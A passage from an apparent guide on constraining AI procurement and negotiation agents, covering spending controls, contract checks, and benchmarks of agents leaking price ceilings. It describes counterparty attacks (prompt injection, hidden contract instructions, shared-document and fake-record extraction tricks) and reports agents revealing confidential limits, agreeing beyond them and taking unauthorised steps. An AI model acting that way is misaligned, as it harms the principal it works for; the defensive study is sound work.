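- **Category and country.** Under Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, a business can allow or block either. Control by individual merchant ID is in private preview, so a business has to request access.
- **Merchant ID.** Cross River's *Authorization controls* can restrict a card to specific merchant locations. According to Highnote's *Spend rules*, only some merchants supply an ID that a rule can match.
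- **Name text.** Lithic's *Announcing Next-Generation Authorization Rules* includes rules that match the merchant's name as it appears in the transaction.
- **Brand.** Airwallex's *Merchant Brand Controls* uses its own ID for each brand, so a business can permit Uber, for example, without listing every location.

A list of merchant IDs is strict, but Alder may have a different ID for each showroom, and a purchase from a showroom whose ID isn't listed would fail. A brand ID avoids that problem but again raises the question of whether affiliates and franchisees are covered.

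A business can limit wallet payments and bank transfers to a list of approved recipients. The Paypers (2026) describes controls from Rain, a payments company, that cover cards and transfers in ordinary currency or stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency's value). The business can set the approved merchants and recipients, and only a human administrator can change them.

A list that only flags purchases has the same weakness as Knight Capital's monitoring screen. An audit by the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that nobody had reviewed 7,805 transactions at known high-risk merchants, including casino ATMs, in the US Defense Department's card-monitoring system. These transactions came to about $388,000. The audit doesn't show that all of them were improper, but it does show that the system meant to find improper ones wasn't doing so. CIGIE's *Purchase Card Initiative Report*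 (2018), which covered 20 US agencies, found that 501 of the 1,255 purchases inspectors had selected as high-risk broke the rules. The most common types included purchases from unauthorised third-party merchants and from prohibited categories. Because the inspectors picked suspicious purchases, the 40% rate is weak evidence about ordinary ones.

### The cost of a tight list

A strict list also excludes good sellers. In an example from PYMNTS, a company approves a renewal with a named supplier, and its agent then finds a cheaper quote elsewhere. The cheaper purchase is within the spending limit, but the approval doesn't cover it.

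Suppose a new seller offers the K1 for $250 when the best approved supplier wants $262. The firm would save $480 on 40 chairs. If checking the new seller takes $600 of staff time, the saving doesn't cover it unless the firm expects to order again. The firm might reasonably refuse, but the agent has to ask the manager to decide unless it has permission to go beyond the list.

Restrictive lists can together rule out every purchase. Mastercard's *Card Controls* warns that some combinations of inclusion and exclusion rules make a card unusable. The chair buyer would have the same problem if it permitted only two models and none of its three suppliers stocked either. It can catch this before the negotiation by checking that at least one approved supplier sells at least one permitted model.

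The firm can also relax the list when the risk is small. It might let the agent buy from unlisted sellers up to $200, with payment after delivery, and require listed sellers for larger orders. The $200 limit has to cover all unlisted sellers together, so that a larger order can't be split to stay under it. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, recommends standing permission for low-value purchases of well-defined digital services and extra verification for a new supplier.

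### What ten permitted purchases add up to

The code checks each purchase against the list separately. Thoughtworks points out that ten individually permitted purchases may make a company more dependent on one supplier, spread sensitive data across several services or create overlapping contracts. Suppose the chair buyer's agent places ten orders over two years and Alder has the best price each time. Every order passes the check, but the firm now owns 400 chairs that take only Alder's spare parts, and the other two suppliers have stopped bidding. The firm has come to depend on Alder without deciding to, and Alder can raise its prices.

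AP2 has little to offer here, because the cumulative constraints in AP2's *Payment Mandate* don't limit one supplier's share of what the firm buys.

The firm can write such a limit itself if it keeps its own purchase history. For example, it could require that no supplier receive more than 60% of its furniture spending over 12 months:

supplier's spending + this order ≤ 0.6 × (all spending + this order)

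Applied literally, this rule blocks the first order of the period, because the first supplier's share is always 100%. The firm could apply the rule only after annual spending passes, say, $30,000. It also has to group companies by their parent when calculating shares, even though it approved them separately. Otherwise Alder Seating and Alder Export would count as two independent suppliers.

Even a correct share is only a rough measure of dependence. A firm that buys all its printer paper from one shop can switch tomorrow, but one that spends $500 a year on software holding all its customer records may find it very hard to leave. Thoughtworks lists exclusivity, switching costs and data access among the commitments that spending figures don't show. Code can count orders, add up payments and stop the eleventh order until the purchasing manager has reviewed the pattern. The manager has to judge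 whether the firm has become too dependent on Alder, and needs to see all ten orders together to do so.

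## Warranties, delivery, renewal and other non-price terms

Suppose fixed code enforces the $300 ceiling, the supplier list and the product codes, but the firm has left the 36-month warranty in the prompt. Alder offers the chairs at $305 with the full warranty, and the code rejects the offer. Alder then cuts the price to $295 and the warranty to 12 months, and the new offer passes every check.

Suppose the lost 24 months of cover are worth $25 a chair to the firm and would cost Alder $18 a chair to provide. Compared with the offer the price check rejected, the deal it allowed saves the firm $400 on 40 chairs but loses it cover worth $1,000, so the firm is $600 worse off. Alder gives up $400 and saves $720, a gain of $320.

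### How a price check shifts pressure to other terms

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of problem in their 1991 multitask model. In the model, an employee divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one it can't. If the employer pays for results on the measured task, the employee moves effort away from the other one. Teachers paid by test scores, for example, may spend less time on skills the test doesn't cover. If the unmeasured task is essential and both tasks draw on the same effort, the best contract may be a flat wage.

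In a negotiation, the seller does the shifting. Its profit on each chair is:

profit = price − cost of the chair − cost of the warranty, delivery and other terms

If a check forces the price down by $10, the seller can still recover the $10 from the last item. If the firm then adds a check on the length of the warranty, the seller can cover fewer parts, deliver later or charge for returns.

The chair buyer should keep the ceiling because it limits losses. The ceiling creates this pressure only when the seller's price is above it, whereas an instruction to get the lowest possible price creates it at any price. A low target, such as $245, is therefore riskier than a ceiling when other terms are unchecked. Holmström and Milgrom's analysis also suggests giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure ones to different people. For the chairs, a lawyer could settle the contract's wording beforehand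 and leave the agent to bargain over the figures.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that a capable model would notice that Alder's second offer is a bad trade. In the paper, agents negotiated car purchases with ten terms, including price, delivery time, warranty and service plan. Each agent had private weights for how much each term mattered to its side. The final agreements followed the first proposed price much more closely than they followed those weights. When only the seller's agent knew the buyer's priorities, the buyer did better and the seller did worse.

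The researchers also had the agents name something to concede and something to demand before each offer. Individual moves then looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. The experiments used Qwen3-235B, with a replication on DeepSeek-R1. Stronger models may bargain better, but a firm that needs a 36-month warranty shouldn't rely on the model to keep it in the agreement.

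### Three kinds of non-price term

Code can enforce some non-price terms as exactly as it enforces a price, but others depend on the wording of the whole contract or on a later judgement.

| Kind of term | Chair example | What code can test before signing | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and options | 36-month warranty; no automatic renewal | The value of the field | Whether the seller keeps the promise |
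| Clauses that depend on other clauses | Warranty exclusions; liability cap | Whether the text matches an approved version | What a new wording would do |
| Standards | "Fit for purpose"; "reasonable efforts" | Whether the approved wording is present | Whether the seller meets the standard |

### Numbers and options

Suppose the firm also wants at least 30 days to pay. The rule could be:

```
permit only if
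       offer.warranty_months   ≥  36
  and  offer.warranty_starts   =  "delivery"
  and  offer.latest_arrival    ≤  mandate.deliver_by
  and  offer.payment_days      ≥  30
  and  offer.auto_renewal      =  "no"
```

The code has to treat a missing field as a failure, because a seller who leaves the renewal field empty hasn't promised that the plan won't renew. Each field also needs an exact meaning. If a 36-month warranty runs from the date of manufacture and the chairs have spent ten months in a warehouse, the firm gets only 26 months. If the seller quotes "six to eight weeks", the code should use eight and count to the day the chairs arrive, not the day they ship.

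Companies recorded contract terms as data long before AI agents negotiated them. *Computable Contracts* (Surden, 2012) describes equity options that firms routinely represent as data records instead of ordinary documents. The parties can also translate some contractual criteria into rules and give a computer data about what each side has done, so that it can compare this with what they promised. *Computable Contracts Explained* (Surden, 2014) adds that this works for only a small, though economically important, subset of contracts. The suitable terms usually have well-defined subjects and raise little legal or factual uncertainty in the average case.

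The parties can sometimes bring a vaguer term into that subset by agreeing on a substitute. Inari's reading notes, *Computable contracts (Surden, 2012)*, give Surden's example of a film that a company may stream only in the United States. Software can estimate a viewer's location from their internet address. The estimate is sometimes wrong, but the parties may prefer it to a written clause that somebody has to enforce by hand. Similarly, the chair buyer can replace "prompt delivery" with a date.

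The fields protect the firm only if they bind the seller. ISDA's *Smart Contracts and Distributed Ledger* (2017), a paper by the derivatives industry's trade association and the law firm Linklaters, describes two ways to combine a contract with code. In the external model, the contract stays in ordinary language and separate code carries out parts of it. If the two differ, the ordinary language prevails. In the internal model, the parties write some clauses in a formal representation, or the contract gives legal effect to an identified piece of code.

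Suppose the warranty field contains 36 months but the contract's prose specifies 12. If the prose prevails, the check has approved a 12-month warranty. The firm should therefore make the fields part of the signed contract, with a clause under which they override any conflicting text.

The ISDA paper also separates operational clauses from non-operational ones. An operational clause requires a definite action when a specified event happens or a specified time arrives, such as a payment calculated from an interest rate and a number of days. The chair contract could include one for late delivery:

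deduction = total × the smaller of (2% × weeks late) and 10%

If an $11,600 order arrives three weeks late, the firm deducts $696. Code can calculate this deduction once the warehouse has logged the chairs' arrival. Before the contract is signed, code can also check that it contains the agreed percentages. The clause makes late delivery costly for the seller but doesn't guarantee that the chairs arrive on time.

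Non-operational clauses concern the wider legal relationship. They include the choice of governing law, a statement that the written document is the entire agreement, and a duty to act in good faith. Software can still check some of these clauses, because ISDA's distinction is about what software can carry out after the parties sign, whereas a mandate check concerns what the deal contains before they sign. For example, although software can't carry out a choice of New York law, it can easily reject a contract whose governing-law field contains anything else.

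### Clauses that depend on the rest of the contract

A 36-month warranty can cover very little. The contract might define a defect as a break in the steel frame, exclude the fabric, wheels and gas lifts, require the firm to register each chair within 14 days, and make it pay the freight on every return. The warranty field would still correctly contain 36.

Liability caps, which limit what a seller must pay when something goes wrong, raise a similar problem. Suppose the cap equals the $11,600 price of the order, and faulty wheels ruin a floor that costs $30,000 to repair. The firm may have to pay the remaining $18,400 itself. Code can read the cap's amount, but not determine from it which losses the cap covers. The contract may exempt negligence from the cap, or it may include an indemnity (a promise to cover the other side's losses) that the cap doesn't limit. A sentence several pages later,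 such as "clause 9 is subject to clause 14", can also change which losses are capped.

The firm can turn some of the warranty terms into fields that code can check. It could require a list of covered parts that includes the wheels and gas lifts, and a field showing that the seller pays the return freight. That helps with the exclusions the firm has thought of, but a seller can still write in others that no field covers, and the code won't detect them.

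ISDA considers a more ambitious remedy, an ontology, which is a formal description of the concepts in a field and the relationships between them. With a good enough ontology for contracts, a computer might be able to interpret a company's statement that it is "duly organised and validly existing" and check it against a company registry. But somebody would first have to decide whether "duly organised" and "validly existing" mean different things, and whether the answer is the same in every legal system.

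Formalizing some clauses would bring little benefit. ISDA's standard derivatives contract has a clause that joins all the transactions between two parties into a single agreement, so that each party's exposure to the other is a net figure. The paper calls this one of the most critical provisions in the contract but says it is hard to see what a computer would do with a formal version. Similarly, a chair buyer doesn't need software that can interpret its liability clause, provided it can confirm that the wording is what its lawyer approved.

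### Standards that get their meaning afterwards

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes legal rules, whose content lawmakers decide before people act, from standards, whose content a court decides afterwards. A speed limit of 60 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Rules typically take more work to create than standards but less work to apply, both for people deciding what to do and for whoever judges them later.

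Kaplow's comparison for laws also works for contracts. Suppose a lawyer charges $2,000 to turn "suitable for office use" into measurable requirements, and applying the vague phrase takes $50 of staff time on each purchase. If the measurable requirements remove that work, the firm recovers the fee after 40 purchases. That makes them worth writing for a firm whose agent buys furniture every week, but not for one that buys chairs once in ten years.

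Extra detail alone doesn't make a term decidable. A duty to use "efforts that are reasonable in view of the weather, strikes and the seller's other orders" is fairly detailed, but somebody still has to judge what was reasonable. A precise rule can also give wrong results. A requirement that each chair support 120 kg would exclude a good chair rated for 115 kg and allow one that holds the weight but tips over backwards.

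ISDA defends vague phrases such as "good faith" on the grounds that nobody can foresee everything that may happen between two parties, and that trying to provide for it all eventually costs more than it is worth. Vagueness can also make a deal possible. The paper quotes an English judge, Lord Wilberforce, who observed that parties sometimes accept wording that means something different to each of them because they can't otherwise agree.

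The chair buyer should therefore want some standards in its contract, such as "fit for purpose", which gives it a claim if the chairs fail in a way that no field covers. Code can check that the clause is present in the approved wording, but not that the chairs will be fit. The firm also has to watch for text that removes such protection. In many legal systems a court can add implied terms to a written agreement, and sellers often try to exclude them. If the mandate lists only required clauses, the check may pass a contract with an extra sentence that excludes every implied promise about quality.

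Casey and Niblett, in *Self-Driving Contracts*, are more optimistic about automating standards. They argue that AI's predictive capabilities increasingly let parties draft contracts that fill their own gaps and interpret their own standards. Two parties could agree to accept a model's verdict on whether the seller had made reasonable efforts, and they might get it faster and more cheaply than a court's. But that verdict would still be a judgement that either side could try to influence through the evidence it submits. It would also come after the firm had signed the contract.

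### Accepting only approved text

The firm can avoid interpreting a contract during the negotiation by having a person do it beforehand. Its lawyer approves a complete text with blanks for the price, quantity, dates and warranty length, and the firm stores a hash of that text. When the agent is about to sign, the code runs a check like this:

```
permit only if
       hash(contract.text)   =  approved.hash
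  and  contract.attachments  is empty
  and  every blank holds a value of the required type
  and  those values pass the mandate's other tests
otherwise refuse or refer
```

If the seller changes "including wheels" to "excluding wheels", the hash no longer matches, and the code refuses the contract or refers it to the purchasing manager. It does the same when the seller corrects a spelling mistake, because the check doesn't depend on whether the change matters.

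Each blank needs a fixed type because a seller could otherwise write "36 (frame only)" where only a number belongs. Differences in file format can also change a document's hash even when the wording is identical. The simplest solution is for the firm's software to generate the final document from its own copy and ask the seller to sign it.

The approved text must not incorporate other text that can change. If it includes the sentence "the seller's current terms of sale also apply", the seller can rewrite those terms on its website without changing the hash. If the seller replies to the order with a confirmation that adds its own conditions, the code should treat that reply as a new offer. Otherwise, the firm could end up in a dispute over whose conditions apply. An entire-agreement clause helps here, although promises made in conversation raise separate problems.

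A single text may be too rigid for a firm that deals with many suppliers. With the pre-approved clauses that Revilla and Saenz describe, the agent can pick among several versions of each clause. But three versions of each of five clauses make 3⁵ = 243 possible contracts, and a lawyer is unlikely to have read them all. A liability cap may be harmless with one version of the warranty but cancel most of another. The firm can approve a shorter list of complete contracts, or have its lawyer write the clauses so that none refers to or limits another.

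Many sellers insist on their own terms, especially when the buyer is small. The firm can still have its lawyer read a seller's standard contract once and, if the terms are acceptable, store the contract's hash. The agent can then buy from that seller repeatedly until the contract changes. However, a bad clause that the lawyer overlooked will pass every time.

### Having a model extract the fields

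When a seller sends an unfamiliar contract, the firm can have a language model read it and fill in the fields, which code then checks. The rule `auto_renewal = "no"` is still exact, but the value it checks is now a model's interpretation of text the seller wrote.

Suppose a contract contains ten clauses that the mandate forbids, and the model has a 5% chance of missing each one, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance of missing at least one is about 40%. Other error rates give these results:

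| Chance of missing each clause | Chance of missing at least one of ten |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 40.1% |
| 10% | 65.1% |

Missing one of ten bad clauses in a contract does not matter if the code rejects the contract because of the other nine. A miss matters more when ten contracts have one bad clause each, because the firm then signs a contract with a clause it has forbidden. A miss also matters when the firm uses the list of extracted clauses to negotiate changes, since the missed clause stays in the contract.

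The errors may not be independent. If the same unusual drafting style causes all of them, the model may miss every clause or none. With a 5% error rate for each clause, the chance of at least one miss can be from 5% to 50%, depending on how the errors overlap. The seller's behaviour makes the estimate even less certain. A seller who knows which model the firm uses can try different wordings until the model overlooks a renewal clause, or can hide an instruction in the contract for the model to record "no renewal".

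A firm can measure a model's error rate on contracts whose clauses a lawyer has already marked, but a small test can easily miss a serious error rate. A model that misses 5% of clauses would still find all 60 in a test of 60 about one time in 20. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, the firm would need about 600 clauses without a miss. Even then, the result would apply to contracts like those tested and might not hold for one written to deceive the model.

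If a second model also reviewed the contract and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, both would miss a given clause only 0.25% of the time, and the chance of missing at least one of ten would fall to about 2.5%. Two models trained on similar text will probably miss some of the same clauses, so the improvement is likely to be smaller. More cautious review also flags more harmless clauses. If the model wrongly flags each of ten harmless clauses 5% of the time, about 40% of acceptable contracts go to the manager unnecessarily.

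To catch some extraction errors, the firm can make the model quote the passage behind each answer and have code check that those exact words appear in the contract. This catches invented passages, but not passages that the model misread or left out. The firm can also have code recognise every paragraph the lawyer has already approved, so that the model reads only the rest. If two clauses are new, a 5% error rate per clause gives about a 10% chance of missing something in them.

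The best protection is to get the seller to sign the extracted fields. The agent sends back a short schedule stating that the warranty lasts 36 months from delivery, that nothing renews automatically and that the schedule overrides all other text. If the model misread the contract, the seller must either correct the schedule, which the code then tests again, or accept it as binding. The seller can include harmful clauses on subjects the schedule doesn't mention, so a long or unusual contract may still need a lawyer.

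### Walmart's negotiations over a fixed menu

Walmart began automating negotiations over such terms before general-purpose chatbots became popular. Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022) reports that the retailer had more than 100,000 suppliers and that about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiating. Hiring enough buyers to negotiate with these smaller suppliers would have cost more than it gained. In January 2021, Walmart Canada started a pilot in which a chatbot negotiated by text with human suppliers.

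Pactum supplied the software for the pilot, which covered purchases for Walmart's own use, such as shopping carts and fleet services. According to ProcureCon Supply Chain's account of the published results, the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the 100 suppliers invited, against a target of 20%, in an average of 11 days. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and gained an average of 35 more days to pay. It later extended the system to transport rates and some goods for resale.

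Savings and payment days are both numbers, so they suit fixed limits and can be converted into each other. If the buyer's cost of capital is 8% a year, paying 35 days later is worth 0.08 × 35/365, or about 0.8% of the amount due. A firm could let its agent accept a slightly smaller discount for a longer payment period at that rate. However, a supplier that borrows at a higher rate loses more from the delay than the buyer gains.

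The pilot's figures are historical and don't show whether suppliers made up for their concessions elsewhere, for instance with slower service. Pactum's chief executive told Fortune (2021) that a large customer like Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability from each supplier deal. That estimate is higher than the pilot's savings, but the two figures measure different things.

Use of such systems has since grown. Liang and Xu write that Walmart has deployed Pactum's language-model agents across thousands of suppliers for small contracts. Revilla and Saenz cite Walmart as an example of fully autonomous negotiation, with AI settling replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items. Pactum claims more than 50 large customers with $55 billion of spending under management, and still lists Walmart among them. It also reports that Honeywell has run over 2,500 autonomous negotiations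 and improved its payment terms by 10%. Pactum is describing its own product, so these figures are better evidence of adoption than of how well the negotiations went.

Pactum's *Capture savings* describes campaigns in which the buyer sets the request and the limits once, and agents then negotiate payment terms, discounts or wider commercial terms with every supplier included. A firm considering such a product should find out whether fixed code enforces those limits or a model merely receives them as instructions. A mistake in the limits also spreads further than a human buyer's mistake would. If someone enters a minimum payment term of 3 days instead of 30, that limit applies to every supplier in the campaign.

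Removing free text from a negotiation can change how the gains are split. Liang and Xu compared negotiations with and without natural-language messages. When two GPT-5-mini agents could exchange only numeric offers, the buyer's share of the gains rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, but with Google's mid-tier and flagship models the split shifted towards the seller. A buyer that wants to use a fixed menu should therefore test it with the model it plans to deploy.

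A menu also limits what suppliers can offer. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* notes that suppliers want to distinguish themselves on more than price. A chair supplier whose truck would otherwise return empty might offer to collect the firm's old chairs for free, which would cost the supplier little and could save the firm several hundred dollars. If the menu has no field for this, the supplier can't offer it. The firm could add a box for other proposals and have a person read them, as long as nothing written there becomes part of the deal without that person's approval.

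## What the agent reveals and promises in conversation

The checks on price, seller and contract terms don't read the agent's messages, so an agent can reveal its price ceiling and still pass all of them. Once Alder knows the ceiling is $300, it can ask for exactly that amount and wait for the agent to accept.

Blocking an order prevents the harm because the firm owes nothing until the order goes out. A disclosure does its harm as soon as the seller reads it, and the firm can't take it back. Code could hold each message before it leaves, since sending a message is a tool call, but a test on a single message can't always determine whether the text reveals the firm's price ceiling.

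### How often agents reveal their limits

Liu's benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, measures both what agents agree to and what they say. It covers 252 situations in 18 areas, including refunds, medical bills, rent and used goods. Each situation appears once with each of seven counterparty tactics, which makes 1,764 scenarios.

The counterparty follows a script. After each rejection or counter-offer, it closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its last offer and its hidden limit. If the agent states its reservation value, the counterparty offers exactly that amount and does not change its offer again. If the agent reveals a weakness, such as a deadline, the counterparty concedes at most half of what it otherwise could have. The principal is also simulated: it answers the agent's requests for approval by fixed rules, and in 30% of situations it tightens the reservation value on the third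 turn.

Because the script always reacts in the same way, Liu could measure the effect of a single sentence. A careful rule-based agent captured 70% of the available gains on average, where 0% means a deal exactly at the limit and 100% means the best deal a faithful agent could reach. When Liu added one sentence stating the reservation value and changed nothing else, the agent's average fell to zero. If the best reachable price for the chairs were $240, the same drop would raise the price from $258 to the $300 limit and cost the firm $1,680 on 40 chairs.

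Liu also added such a sentence to the first messages of two language models. In negotiations that ended in a deal both with and without the sentence, and where the model hadn't already revealed its limit, adding it reduced the model's share of the available gains by about 30 percentage points.

The main test ran 17 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) on 1,435 of the scenarios. Depending on the model, they revealed the principal's limit in 2% to 80% of episodes and agreed to a deal beyond it in 1% to 26%. Sixteen of the 17 revealed the limit more often than they broke it. In one episode, the model with the best overall score asked an internet provider for a $165 credit but added that it needed "at or above $145", and the provider's script settled at $145.

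When the principal tightened the limit partway through, 13% of the later agreements met only the old limit. A price check against the current limit would have blocked those deals but wouldn't have prevented the disclosures.

Liu's headline measure, faithful success, requires the right outcome with no deal beyond the limit, no unauthorised step and no disclosure of confidential facts. The models achieved it in 6% to 75% of scenarios. Of the 13,755 agreements they reached, 48% involved at least one breach. This table compares each tactic with a cooperative counterparty, averaged over the models:

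| Tactic | What the counterparty does | Change in faithful success (points) | Change in breaches (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowball | Starts with a very poor offer and concedes slowly | −7 | +6 |
| Stonewalling | Claims that its offer is final | −9 | +3 |
| Information extraction | Asks for a private fact or the limit under a pretext | −3 | +4 |
| False urgency | Claims that its offer is about to expire | 0 | +1 |
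| Prompt injection | Puts an instruction to the agent in its message | −12 | +16 |
| False authority | Invents a legal or policy cap | +1 | 0 |

The changes under false urgency and false authority, and the rise in breaches under stonewalling, could easily be chance. Prompt injection did the most damage, but the rate at which models revealed their limits changed by no more than 3 points under any tactic. Most of those disclosures would apparently have happened with a cooperative seller too, so a firm can't prevent them just by detecting attacks.

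The scenarios are synthetic, and Liu tested no frontier models, so the best current agents may reveal much less. A disclosure may also do less harm in practice, because today's language models often fail to exploit a limit they have learned. On the other hand, Liu's detector matches only exact figures and distinctive phrases, so it misses paraphrases.

### What a code guard changes

Liu tried several remedies on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. They included a checklist of an agent's duties, a long set of loyalty instructions from an earlier benchmark, PrincipalBench, and a code guard that checks binding steps, much like the chair buyer's policy engine.

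| Setup | Faithful success | Episodes with a deal | Deals beyond the limit | Unauthorised steps | Any confidential disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 30% | 59% | 4% | 12% | 54% |
| Duty checklist | 30% | 55% | 3% | 8% | 49% |
| PrincipalBench instructions | 23% | 26% | 3% | 3% | 35% |
| Code guard | 33% | 54% | 0% | 2% | 57% |

The guard removed nearly all the unauthorised agreements but did not reduce disclosure. Its 3-point gain in faithful success wasn't statistically significant. The PrincipalBench instructions reduced disclosures, but the model then closed fewer than half as many deals. These results come from one small model, so they are weak evidence about the size of the effects. The guard should fail to reduce disclosure with any model, though, because it never reads the messages.

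### Filters on outgoing messages

The simplest filter searches each message for the price ceiling, written in digits such as "300". It misses rewordings such as "three hundred" and blocks a harmless question about whether the frame holds 300 pounds.

A firm could use the narrower test that Liu uses for scoring, which checks whether the figure and wording about limits appear in the same sentence. This test lets the agent discuss frames, but it misses "Our figure is $300. We can't go higher," because the figure and the wording are in different sentences. More patterns would catch more careless disclosures, but they wouldn't stop a seller who has got the model to cooperate, since the seller can ask for the ceiling in French or in cents.

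A second language model can judge the meaning of a message instead of its exact words, so it can recognise paraphrases. But a judgement about meaning can be manipulated. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, attacked privacy defences that rely on the agent's own model to notice when somebody is asking for private information. One of these defences had held earlier attacks to between 1.9% and 3.0% of the private items. Three new attacks extracted between 43.8% and 75.6%, without any prompt injection:

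- The attacker invites the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, which looks like ordinary work and not like a request for information.
- The attacker mixes true and false records and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The entries it refuses to delete are the true ones.
- The attacker makes the request in one channel and collects the answer in another, so the agent doesn't connect the two.

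Alder could do the same by sending a delivery-planning sheet with a blank cell for "buyer's approved maximum", or by listing $280, $300 and $320 and asking the agent to remove the figures that don't apply.

Shim and colleagues' own defence, FlowSeal, puts the filter outside the agent. Code labels private records by where they came from and intercepts every attempt to write or share something. When the text needs interpretation, a separate model compares it with the protected records. That model doesn't see the conversation, and the agent can't bypass it. Leakage fell to between 0% and 3.3%, and the agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, against 75.9% for the best of the other defences.

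The filter is well designed, but a model still makes the final judgement about the text. The researchers left prompt injection out of their threat model and tested the filter on personal records, not price limits. A price limit is harder to protect this way because it may not be clear from a single message whether that message reveals the limit.

*Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (Nakatsu and Wang, 2026) describes an October 2026 experiment that allows a small comparison between a fixed rule and a model judge. AI sales agents pitched to a scripted gatekeeper. In one setup, the gatekeeper demanded that the agents follow a link to a confidentiality agreement, which their rules forbade, and the conversation stalled. A model then wrote a message to restart it. A model judge reviewed the message, and a fixed phrase check searched it for required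 wording.

Over five runs, the judge approved four of the five messages, but the phrase check rejected all five. The software sent a prewritten message instead, and the gatekeeper granted a meeting every time. The gatekeeper granted no meetings in five other runs with no recovery message.

These results are weak evidence for message filters in general. The researchers wrote the fixed message to satisfy the gatekeeper's known rules, while the model's instructions left out one of the required ideas. They also didn't keep the rejected messages, so nobody can check what was missing. The phrase check tested for required wording, not whether a message was true or gave away a secret. The experiment does support having code insert the wording, instead of asking a model to write it, when a firm knows the exact words it needs.

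### Keeping the secret from the model

A model can't reveal a figure that it has never received. The chair buyer could therefore keep the ceiling in code and have the model do only the writing:

1. The firm enters $300 in software that the model can't read.
2. Code chooses the next offer, say $258, and gives the model only that figure.
3. The model writes a message to go with the offer.
4. Code sends the message along with a structured offer at $258.
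5. Code reads the price in Alder's structured reply and decides whether to accept, refuse or make another offer.

If Alder persuades the model to state the firm's limit, the model can only guess.

The division comes from *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which describes a system that bargained over goods from Craigslist, a classified advertising site. One component reduced each incoming message to a short code such as `propose(price=150)`. A second chose the next move, and a third found a suitable sentence from earlier human conversations, such as "How about [price]?", and filled in the number. In one version, a trained model chose the type of move and a rule set the price, for instance halfway between the two sides' current proposals.

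He et al. separated strategy from text generation to get more control over strategy and less repetitive or ungrammatical text. The same separation can keep the negotiating limit secret, provided the component that writes the text never receives it, although secrecy wasn't their aim.

The drawback is that the code now has to do the bargaining. A simple schedule of offers may be good enough on price, since a fixed rule captured more of the gains than GPT-4o-mini in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. But a schedule can't account for the value of an unexpected proposal, such as free removal of the firm's old chairs. As in He and colleagues' mixed version, the firm could let the model choose whether to repeat its offer, concede or ask for a longer warranty, and have code set any figure.

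Liu didn't test this arrangement, and every model in the benchmark had the reservation value in its prompt. Most of the evidence for withholding secrets concerns personal data. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) used one model to select the data a task needed before any contact with the outside party. A second model then held the conversation with only that data. A single question with an invented context, such as an alien invasion in which the user's data would help save the Earth, cut an ordinary Gemini Ultra agent's protection of private data from 94% to 45%. AirGapAgent still protected 97%.

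Longer conversations were harder to protect. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues adapted AirGapAgent to a travel-planning test with many turns, and 67.3% of privacy attacks succeeded (*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, 2025). The adapted version either blocked an item or passed it in full, so the agent received every detail of anything relevant to the task. A price ceiling is relevant to a price negotiation, so a filter based on relevance would pass it to the model. The chair buyer needs a rule that withholds the ceiling because it is secret.

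Abdelnabi and colleagues' own design held privacy attacks to 5.5% in the same comparison. It has two parts, which they call firewalls:

- One makes the user's data less precise before the agent receives it. A home address becomes "the Paris area", for example.
- The other turns each incoming message into fields such as price per night. Fixed code rejects values of the wrong type and replaces names with labels such as "hotel_3", so the agent never reads the other side's own words.

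In a larger travel test with GPT-5, privacy attacks succeeded 88.5% of the time without firewalls, 20.7% with only the firewall on incoming messages, and 7.8% with both firewalls. Keeping the other side's persuasion away from the model therefore greatly reduced disclosures, even though the model still held all the private data.

The chair buyer couldn't copy these rules unchanged, because they allow the agent to share a budget as a range. Telling Alder that the budget is "$250 to $300" would reveal the ceiling. The firewall on incoming messages also lets through false values of the right type and products the user doesn't need. Most of the remaining manipulation in the tests was upselling with valid products or add-ons.

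Information-flow systems such as CaMeL and FIDES label data and use the labels to decide where it may go. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both as versions of a two-model pattern in which the model that plans the agent's actions doesn't read untrusted text. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), CaMeL leaves the model unchanged and checks each tool call against the origin of the data in it.

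*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which can store a value in a variable so that the planning model sees the variable's name but not its content. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents that use tools. The chair buyer could put its ceiling in such a variable. A ceiling typed into the prompt would be unprotected, because FIDES treats system instructions and user messages as public.

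*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) also proposes labels for reply channels, so that the system can require a reply to draw only on sources whose labels allow them to reach that channel. If the firm marks its ceiling as confidential but still includes it in the model's input, a strict version of this rule would block every message to Alder. The firm would have to remove the ceiling from the input before the agent could negotiate.

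Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that CaMeL and FIDES suit open conversation poorly because both assume that trusted instructions can settle the agent's actions in advance. In a negotiation, each reply from the seller can change what the agent should do next. That is a reason to use these systems to protect the ceiling and leave the conversation to a model that isn't given the ceiling.

### What the pattern of offers reveals

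A seller may be able to infer the ceiling from the agent's offers even if the model is never given that figure. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of a woman whose agent negotiates a health-insurance premium with a private budget of $3,000. The agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The shrinking steps suggest a limit close to $3,000.

Rani models an agent's offers with this formula, where *t* is the round, *T* is the number of rounds and *α* sets how quickly the agent concedes:

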